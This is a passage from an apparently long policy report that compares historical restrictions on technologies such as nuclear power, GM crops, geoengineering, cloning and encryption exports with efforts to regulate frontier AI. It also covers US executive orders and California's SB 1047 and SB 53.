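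Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old law, and countries can still ban them. The old law also covers plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide, however small the change, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Nearly all the GM crops grown elsewhere have one or both of those traits. Europe has therefore eased its rules for a newer technology but left the limit on the older one almost unchanged, 27 years after the moratorium began.

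### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles that aircraft spray into the stratosphere. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Even if these rough figures are far too optimistic, no other technology in this group would offer as large a benefit for as little money.

For a long time climate scientists mostly avoided solar geoengineering, partly because they feared that a cheap fix would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected atmospheric chemists, published a paper on it, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Work outside the laboratory met much stronger resistance. The SPICE project in Britain planned to test its equipment by spraying water from a balloon on a long hose. The project's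 leaders postponed the test in September 2011, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. The leaders cancelled the test in 2012, citing a patent application that gave some of the engineers a conflict of interest.

In SCoPEx, Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They first wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison estimates that the protest made the cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely, compared with 10 to 30 points for SPICE.

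No binding treaty forbids solar geoengineering. Countries that belong to the UN's biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but the decision is not enforceable and the United States is not a member. The limit has worked because universities and funders care about their reputations, so it works less well on people who don't. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released sulphur from balloons in Mexico, less than 10 grams a flight, without asking permission. Mexico responded by announcing a ban.

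Since then, research funding has become easier to find, but laws have become stricter. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million from investors. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, because global warming is not yet very costly and the cooling would take effect within months or years. The main loss so far is that nobody knows whether it would work safely, and opponents of the experiments cite this as a reason to stop them.

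### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people. Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States has never passed a federal law against it, although the Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop it and several states ban it. No one has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

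Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made such work a specific crime in 2021. Since December 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for heritable gene editing, through a clause in an annual spending law. The clause expires every year, but this temporary limit has lasted because Congress has kept renewing it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

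This restraint is easy to overrate because the value forgone so far is probably small, though no one has put a convincing figure on it. Cloning worked badly (Dolly was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs), and few people wanted a clone. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened.

That may be changing. In 2025 the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be safe, with backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The same year, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. The bans will be harder to maintain if investors come to see a market for heritable editing.

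### What people conclude from such cases

Korzekwa's article summarises research by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, into technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives to pursue them. The cases were nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but none took place until several vaccines had been approved in the usual way. He concludes that social norms, especially when backed by enforceable rules, can hold back very valuable technologies.

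He is cautious about this conclusion, mainly because he is unsure whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. Society would gain from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but a utility or drug company could collect only a fraction of that gain.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, gives a much longer list. It includes Japan's 250-year restriction of firearms, the Soviet Union's abandoned computer network and radiological weapons that three governments gave up. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a bomb. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that exist are more memorable than weapons that nobody built. Some of his examples are doubtful cases of restraint, such as DARPA's retreat from AI during the second winter, which had more to do with disappointment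 than caution. Maas doesn't expect restraint of AI to be easy. Past abandonments tended to involve long, uncertain development with nothing profitable along the way, one institution in charge, and public dislike, and he found these features weaker or missing in AI.

Harrison looked for cases where people protested against a technology that companies or governments badly wanted. Besides geoengineering and GM crops, he included nuclear weapons, Germany's exit from nuclear power, fossil fuels and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He thinks protests made Europe's moratorium on GM crops 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, and Germany's nuclear exit 10 to 30 points more likely. He spent only a few hours on most of the cases and has taken part in AI protests, so these numbers are closer to informed guesses than measurements.

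Licensing agencies, courts, funders and ethics boards imposed the five limits, and the rest of the economy kept growing. None of the limits needed the worldwide police state that some opponents of a long halt to AI say it would require. Work that stops in one country also doesn't automatically move to another, because leading research depends on a few places with the right people, money and laws. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, so preventing an invention takes less force than preventing its spread. These are good reasons to take this ordinary kind of restraint seriously. The five cases cover about half a century, though, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could keep a limit in place for several centuries.

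### How the limits lasted

In most of these cases, a project needed permission from many people, any of whom could refuse. Shoreham had a federal licence but lacked a county's cooperation. A GM crop could pass its risk assessment and still not get enough governments' support, and even with that support, France might refuse to grow it. Regulators also had little reason to take chances. Korzekwa points out that people blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly ever for rejecting something that would have gone well.

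Scientists' norms mattered most before there was an industry. A field may have only a few hundred active researchers, who depend on one another for jobs, funding and publication. This makes a taboo easy to enforce, but it also means one respected person can end it, as Crutzen did with geoengineering. He Jiankui had less standing and violated a stronger norm, and other scientists united against him. Norms of this kind would have been easier to establish in AI before about 2015, when universities did much of the leading research, than they are now that it takes place inside companies.

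Limits on use can also keep a technology expensive. The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a fixed fraction each time total production doubles:

c(n) = c₁ × n^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, n is the number built so far, and b sets how quickly costs fall with experience. Suppose each doubling of n cuts the cost by 20 percent. If a rule holds total production to an eighth of what it would have been, the industry misses three doublings, and each unit costs 1/0.8³, or about 1.95 times as much. The higher price still discourages buyers after the rule is gone. Korzekwa argues that this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. It would explain why repealing a limit doesn't quickly restore an industry, and why an observer might blame the old rule when little is built after its repeal.

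All five technologies also had acceptable substitutes. People burned coal and gas, flew at ordinary speed, ate conventional maize and had embryos screened. Few voters felt that they had given anything up, so the public never really reached the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which it discovers what it must sacrifice for a solution. Korzekwa also notes that opponents keep citing disasters such as Fukushima decades later, which helps preserve a norm against a technology after news coverage stops.

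### How AI compares

The table rates each technology on five features that should affect how hard it is to hold back. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | General usefulness | Cost of entry | Military rivalry | Ease of copying | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Electricity and heat | Billions of dollars per plant | Strong for weapons, weak for power plants | Hard | About a decade per plant |
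| Supersonic airliners | Fast travel for a few | Billions of dollars per design | Weak for airliners | Hard | A decade or more per design |
| GM crops | Farming | Over $100 million per new trait | None | Easy once farmers have the seed | About a decade per trait |
| Solar geoengineering | Cooling the planet | Small tests cheap, deployment billions a year | Weak so far | Fairly easy for a state | Cooling within months or years |
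| Cloning and heritable editing | Reproduction and medicine | Low for a fertility laboratory | None so far | Fairly easy for specialists | A generation to see the full effects |
| Frontier AI | Most work done on a computer | Billions of dollars | Strong | Very easy once someone has the trained model | Months between models |

AI's general usefulness is the strongest reason to think limits on it won't last. A broad ban on AI would affect most industries, whereas a ban on supersonic flight annoyed only a few manufacturers and airlines. AI developers can also collect much of the value themselves, as Anthropic's revenue shows, so Korzekwa's doubt about whether anyone was tempted does not apply to AI. But a halt to training would let people keep using existing models, so it would resemble the supersonic ban more than a limit on use would.

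The high cost of entry makes limits on AI easier to enforce, at least for now. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they need chips and data centers that governments can find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that restrictions on training runs above about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations should be enforceable for some time. They doubt this would last, because better software lets developers reach the same performance with less computing. They cite two estimates from image recognition, in which the required computing halves every 9 or 16 months. Over five years, the time a constraint must last to count as durable here, it would fall by a factor of between 13 and 100. If the price of computing also halves every two and a half years, the cost of training falls by a factor of about 54 to 400. Regulators would have to keep lowering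 the threshold to catch equally capable models.

This would be an unfamiliar task for regulators. The FAA used speed as a proxy for noise and could keep the same limit for half a century because the speed of sound does not change. A limit on computing power uses computing as a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two shifts every year. Korzekwa adds that a data center training an AI model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can disguise a nuclear power plant. However, a long halt would probably slow software improvements too, since talent and money would go elsewhere.

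The five cases are least useful for judging how military rivalry would affect limits on AI, because the civil limits did not apply to the armed forces. The US Navy kept building nuclear reactors when utilities stopped, and fighter pilots kept flying faster than sound. Limits on commercial AI might last longer if they also exempted the military, but they would then miss some of the systems that people fear most.

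Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a technology that armies did want. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from their history. One lesson comes from the years just after the Second World War, when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The treaty that did limit the spread of nuclear weapons came more than twenty years later, after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. If AI follows that pattern, a crisis may lead governments to discuss ambitious limits for a few years, but rivals will accept only those that don't lock in one side's advantage. Harrison offers the more hopeful example of Sweden, which could have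 built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968, partly because of public opposition.

Copying is harder to prevent in AI than in most of these cases. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it within hours, and no regulator can recall it. This weakens limits on release much more than limits on training, because a model has to be trained before it can be copied.

The FAA took 53 years to reconsider its ban, but supersonic aircraft changed so slowly that the delay did little damage to the rule's purpose. AI changes faster, so rules for it could stop serving their purpose within a couple of years. For the same reason, AI developers lose much more from a pause of a given length. A six-week pause like Anthropic's would hardly matter to a company building a reactor.

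Korzekwa also points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number built, so a limit that stopped nine out of ten nuclear plants removed most of the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a limit as effective as the one on nuclear power would still fail.

### Whether these are the right cases

Erdil and Besiroglu object to the comparison. They ask whether AI could raise the growth of the world economy to more than 30 percent a year, and whether regulation would prevent it. Few if any technologies that could multiply output tenfold have existed, so there are almost no examples of regulating them. The closest example they find is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and Parliament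 eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has been only partly effective.

England's laws remained law for decades, but they would fail this report's test for a constraint because they did not bind. They were meant to stop machinery from spreading abroad after English manufacturers already had it, so they are weaker evidence about whether a government could have stopped its own manufacturers from building a better machine. Erdil and Besiroglu also set a demanding standard. They think regulation is unlikely to hold growth down for several decades, but readily accept that it could cause a delay. A limit that held for six or eight years would count as lasting in this report but would hardly matter to their forecast.

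Harrison answers a similar argument by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman concludes that general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lead to other inventions, always proliferate. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press of its own until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in. Harrison replies that general-purpose technologies are the wrong reference class, because restraint depends on who is developing a technology and why people want to stop it. He argues that individual tinkerers developed printing and electricity, while a handful of very large companies are developing frontier AI during a rivalry between states. He would compare frontier AI with nuclear power or GM crops. He also points out that 300 years is a long time to hold out, even if the effort eventually fails.

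The last point is the strongest part of his reply. His account of the inventors is less convincing, because large companies soon took over electricity and the telephone, and nobody restrained either technology for long. A technology's usefulness also can't be separated from what drives its development, since it is the reason the companies are spending the money. Europe's rejection of GM crops shows that governments can refuse a profitable product from powerful companies for more than a quarter of a century, but not that they would refuse something their armies wanted and most of their voters used at work.

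Both sides may be right about different limits. The record of proliferation mostly concerns technologies that people could already use, and it gives little reason to expect success in keeping existing AI models out of offices or stopping them from crossing borders. The five cases more closely resemble a narrow limit on training new models, where there are few developers, the equipment is visible and the public has an alternative. It would not be historically unusual for such a limit to last five years or more, provided that it survived military rivalry, which none of the five fully faced.

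## Restrictions that were lifted, and how long laws last

The limits on nuclear power, supersonic flight, genetically modified crops, geoengineering and cloning have eased only partly, if at all. Four other restrictions ended or lost most of their force, after periods ranging from a few years to 31 years. Reassuring evidence, commercial pressure, a change of government and unenforceable rules all contributed, usually in combination.

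### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting genes from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

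This moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories with NIH funding had to do riskier experiments in more tightly sealed rooms, and often with weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

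Public alarm peaked after the scientists had acted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, halted the riskier experiments for several months. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, but none passed. That summer, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, even if it carried foreign genes. NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and had exempted most experiments by 1982.

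Commercial pressure also favored lifting the restrictions. Genentech, founded in 1976, made human insulin in bacteria two years later, which gave politicians a reason to want the work to continue. Most of the scientists who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. Still, of the four cases, this is the clearest example of people lifting a restriction because they had learned something. It may be hard to repeat with AI. Evidence about one strain of bacteria applied to thousands of experiments because so many laboratories used that strain, whereas a safety test of one model is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

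### Britain's Locomotive Acts

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam traction engines in mind, which were heavy, damaged roads and frightened horses. In 1878 it dropped the flag requirement, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead.

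Nobody sold practical petrol cars until the late 1880s, so for about the first two-thirds of the time the act was in force, it restricted only steam vehicles. It then began to matter to people with money. The promoter Harry Lawson bought up British rights to foreign motor patents and launched the Daimler Motor Company in January 1896, when his customers could not legally drive faster than walking pace. In 1895, a Liberal government had introduced a bill to lift the restrictions on light vehicles, but it lost office before the bill passed. The Conservatives passed a similar bill in 1896. It removed the requirement for a walking attendant for vehicles under three tons and allowed speeds of up to 14 miles per hour, which officials reduced to 12.

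Commercial pressure and a new kind of vehicle ended this restriction, though no study had shown that cars were safe. The change of government only delayed its end. Parliament then regulated cars in other ways, requiring number plates and driving licences from 1904 and a driving test from 1935. These rules about who could drive and how lasted much longer than the speed limit they replaced.

### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

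Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. His administration counted more than 60, but only about 20 proved usable. Research on newer lines stayed legal without federal money, and in 2004 Californians approved $3 billion of state funding for stem cell research.

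Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to loosen President Bush's limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but Bush vetoed both bills. In 2007 researchers also found a way to make similar cells from adult skin, which weakened the case for using embryos. President Obama still reversed the policy by executive order in March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. The disagreement was about the moral status of embryos, which new evidence could not have settled.

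Obama's order left in place an older restriction on the same research. Since 1996, Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that bars federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed. Federal grants could therefore pay for work on new cell lines but not for deriving them. A president can end a predecessor's policy without Congress, but ending the clause would take a majority in Congress willing to fight over it.

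Jeffries's essay against restricting technology, *Technophobia has a body count*, cites a 2011 estimate that Bush's limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research delayed the first stem cell treatments for type 1 diabetes and one form of blindness by at least five years. This estimate is hard to check. Jeffries also writes that Bush "froze" the funding, but the NIH had not funded such research before 2001. Although the restriction slowed the field, NIH spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from about $10 million in 2002 to about $88 million in 2008.

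### Export controls on encryption

During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. From 1992 it readily approved exports of mass-market software only if the secret key was 40 bits or shorter. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption in the United States and one with weak encryption abroad.

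Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, which a computer trying a million a second would get through in under 13 days. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using otherwise idle computers. The government later accepted 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as long to search. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Foreign customers had little reason to buy products that used 40-bit or 56-bit keys.

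Strong encryption was also reaching other countries despite the export controls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls were costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreigners.

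In January 2000 the Clinton administration, which had defended the controls for years, allowed companies to export strong encryption to most countries after a single review. It probably would not have done so only because the controls were hard to enforce. The government could still enforce them against Netscape and Microsoft, which could not hide what they sold, but those companies could show that obeying the controls was pointless, and they lobbied hard to have them removed.

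The spread of PGP is a better guide to limits on releasing AI models than to limits on training them. The 40-bit limit also shows that a technical threshold can fail while the law stays the same, because faster computers gradually made the permitted encryption useless.

### How long the restrictions lasted

The table adds the five cases that lasted longer. Each length is measured from the restriction's start to its main easing, or to December 2026 if it is still in force. Several of the starting dates are debatable.

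| Restriction | Start | End or easing | Length in years | Legal form | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 1974 | Ended 1975 | 0.6 | Voluntary agreement | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 1976 | Eased from 1979, most work exempt by 1982 | 3–6 | Condition of federal funding | Reassuring evidence, then commercial interest |
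| Locomotive Acts (Britain) | 1865 | Eased for light vehicles in 1896 | 31 | Act of Parliament | Commercial pressure, a new type of vehicle |
| Stem cell funding limits (US) | 2001 | Ended 2009 | 8 | Presidential policy | Change of government |
| 40-bit limit on encryption exports (US) | 1992 | Ended by 2000 | 8 | Export regulations | Unenforceability, commercial pressure |
| Nuclear power (US) | Mid-1970s | Eased from 2024 | About 50 | Licensing law, agency rules, state bans | Demand for electricity, political support |
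| Supersonic flight over land (US) | 1973 | Still in force, repeal proposed in 2026 | 53 | Agency rule | Presidential order, quieter designs |
| GM crops (EU) | 1999 | Eased in 2026 for some gene-edited plants, not yet in effect | 27 | Moratorium, then EU law and national bans | A newer technique |
| Solar geoengineering experiments | 2011 | Funding eased in 2025, some US states now ban it | 14 | Mostly scientific norms | New funders |
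| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | 1997 | Still in force | 29 | National laws, US funding clauses | None so far |

Officials or scientists could end most of the short-lived restrictions without a legislative vote. The Locomotive Acts, which only Parliament could change, lasted far longer. This is at best a tendency, since the ban on supersonic flight is an agency rule and has outlasted nearly everything else in the table. For most of that time, few people wanted it repealed.

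Some restrictions that lasted five years would not count as lasting constraints. The stem cell policy ran for more than seven years but ended at the first change of president. The encryption limit survived the change from George H. W. Bush to Clinton, so it counts as a lasting constraint on companies such as Netscape, although it did little to restrict anyone willing to download PGP.

### Why the table gives no base rate

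The restrictions in five of the table's ten rows still mostly hold, but that does not mean a new restriction has an even chance of lasting. Each case was included because of its outcome, either that restraint succeeded or that it ended. Other collections have the same problem. AI Impacts and Matthijs Maas looked for technologies that people had held back. Jeffries mentions scribes who smashed printing presses, a painter who thought photography would kill painting, and workers who feared robots in the 1920s, and concludes that every new fear is "a rerun".

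Suppose, for example, that 100 technologies face serious demands for limits, and 20 end up with limits that last. A writer interested in restraint hears of 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the other cases. That writer lists 16 successes and 8 failures, so restraint appears to work two-thirds of the time. A writer interested in panics hears of 10 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the other cases, and lists 2 successes and 64 failures, a success rate of 3 percent. Both lists are accurate, but the true rate is 20 percent.

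Adding more cases would not help if people kept choosing them in the same way. Collections like this one are useful for showing that something can happen, and how. To estimate how often it happens, researchers have to choose the cases before they know the outcomes. The lengths in the table are also hard to average because some restrictions are still in force. Those have lasted 29 or 53 years so far, and leaving them out would make restrictions look shorter-lived than they are.

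### Policies that narrowly passed or failed

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied referendums held since 1900 in a selection of US states, where the vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He traced what happened to more than 800 policies, including those that failed. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) describes the research.

Close votes help because policies that pass easily differ from those that fail badly. They are more popular, for one thing, and might have become law eventually whatever happened in that election. If a policy that won easily is still in place decades later, its popularity may be the reason. But a policy that won 50.3 percent of the vote is on average much like one that won 49.7 percent, and bad weather or another contest on the ballot could have reversed either result. A later difference between narrow winners and narrow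 losers should therefore come from the result itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and the effect it estimates is

τ(t) = lim(m→0⁺) E[Y(t) | m] − lim(m→0⁻) E[Y(t) | m]

Here m is the margin above or below the threshold, and Y(t) is 1 if the policy is in place t years after the vote and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of narrow winners in place, and the second is the share of narrow losers that have been adopted anyway.

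Freitas-Groff found that passing a policy raised the chance that it would be in place 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. The gap starts at 100 points because only the policies that passed are in place at first. About 40 points of the decline came from failed proposals that were adopted later, and about 20 from policies that passed but were later dropped.

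Local votes on land conservation give some idea of how defeated proposals return. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method and found that towns where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passed. This suggests that the defeat of an AI bill in one session would be a poor guide to whether a similar law existed ten years later.

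Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. He found no sign that policies persist by winning people over or building their own support. Policies with a larger fiscal effect did not disappear any faster, which counts against the idea that only trivial rules survive. If he is right, fading alarm about AI would protect existing limits. Coffee's sine curve implies that it would weaken them, because in banking, lobbyists keep working after the public has moved on. The two views may apply to different policies. Freitas-Groff found somewhat less persistence where a policy affected more people or attracted more news coverage before the election, and AI companies will probably keep paying attention to a law that delays their next model.

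### Federal programmes and agencies

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme created in the United States between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of being substantially changed or ended, including a 1 percent chance of being ended. About 15 percent were gone within 20 years, though the risk fell for programmes that survived the first decade or so.

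If the risk *h* is the same each year, the share still unchanged after *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

If 4 to 5 percent of programmes end or change substantially each year, between 77 and 82 percent would get through five years without doing either, and about 95 percent would still exist in some form. These survival rates are high, but most programmes spend money on people who will defend them, while a limit on training models takes something away from a few companies. Berry and his colleagues also found that programmes were at greater risk when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation, so an average over all years probably overstates a programme's chances of survival after a change of power.

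Agencies seem to be more vulnerable than programmes. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by 1997, and linked many of the terminations to changes of party in Congress and the White House. Other agencies usually took over their functions, though. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Congress had already lifted the commission's strictest rules in 1980, when it removed much of the commission's control over prices.

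### When Congress changes its laws

Congress can also amend a law without repealing it. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that major laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Amendments were more likely if different parties had controlled Congress and the presidency when the law passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. Unified coalitions can write the law they want and protect it, while a compromise leaves more people wanting changes. In a later project report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, Maltzman again found that Congress sooner amended laws passed under divided government.

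That seems to contradict another finding that Patashnik described. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied repeals and found that Congress was more likely to repeal partisan laws. A law that the whole majority party had supported was at greater risk than one supported by half of each party. But the first finding concerns amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A bipartisan compromise may need frequent adjustment without having opponents who want it repealed. Also, a law passed while one party controls the government may still have votes from both parties.

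Both findings apply to any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028. With a Democratic Congress, a Republican president and a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, such a law would almost certainly need votes from both parties. It would probably face less risk of repeal than a party-line law but more risk of early amendment. An amendment could be enough to end a limit on training, since raising its threshold by one digit could exempt every model that developers plan to train.

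The timing of repeals also suggests that five years is a lenient test of whether a law will last. Ragusa and Birkhead found that a law's risk of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs it, so an AI law that survived five years could still face its highest risk of repeal later.

### Whether the results apply to rules on technology

Most of the policies in these studies have nothing to do with technology. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, which are the closest match to Freitas-Groff's data. His results suggest that most of these measures could still be law decades from now. However, many of them are local, and he studied state policies. Data centers also bring tax revenue and will probably stay in the news, so attention may not fade as it did for the typical referendum he studied.

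Federal limits on AI seem less secure. In the few cases from Congress that Freitas-Groff examined, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so a narrow win may matter less there. Patashnik warns that policies tend to run into trouble when their benefits are spread across the public but their costs fall heavily on a few. Limits on frontier training are an extreme case, because everyone would benefit from a lower risk of disaster while a handful of companies paid for it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 survived years of Republican attempts to repeal it, but Congress removed two provisions that fit this pattern, the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to restrain Medicare spending.

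Patashnik also thinks policies last longer when people make investments that depend on them and would be costly to reverse. A licensing system for AI might gain defenders this way if, for example, insurers and auditors came to earn their living from it. A temporary halt to training would create few such investments, and AI companies' largest commitments, to chips and data centers, would give them a reason to oppose it.

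None of these studies measures whether a surviving rule still affects what people do. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last so long that technology may make them obsolete before politicians repeal them. The 40-bit limit was nearly obsolete after eight years, and a fixed computing threshold for AI could become obsolete sooner. A threshold that no longer restricted anyone would still appear as a surviving law in data like his.

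## What governments have imposed on AI since 2023

Governments began writing rules for frontier models only in 2023, so nobody can yet calculate how long they last. A few let regulators stop a company from releasing a model. Most only require companies to disclose information or hire an auditor, and a fast-growing number restrict data centers. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to cap the capability of the models developers may train.

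### Federal orders and the fight over state laws

President Biden signed the first substantial American measure, an executive order, on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave no official the power to block the training. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, just under 15 months after Biden signed it. By outside estimates, the first models clearly above the threshold came out the following month.

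In May 2025, the Trump administration also cancelled Biden's "diffusion rule", two days before companies had to start complying with it. The rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries.

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year block on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the block. After another attempt failed in December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states run by both parties kept legislating, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

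Trump has preferred to get promises from the companies themselves. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for later regulation, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Biden had obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including safety tests before release. Breaking a public promise to a president hurts a company politically, but probably much less after that president leaves office.

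### State laws on frontier models

California came close to giving an American official real power over the release of a model. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

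California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. He was also under heavy pressure. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy". Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that it was not certain of this.

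Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker bill by the same senator. SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not let the state block a release, but it requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns.

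SB 53 makes some voluntary commitments enforceable, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company's framework ruled out training beyond a certain point without particular safeguards, California could fine the company for training past that point without them. But the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

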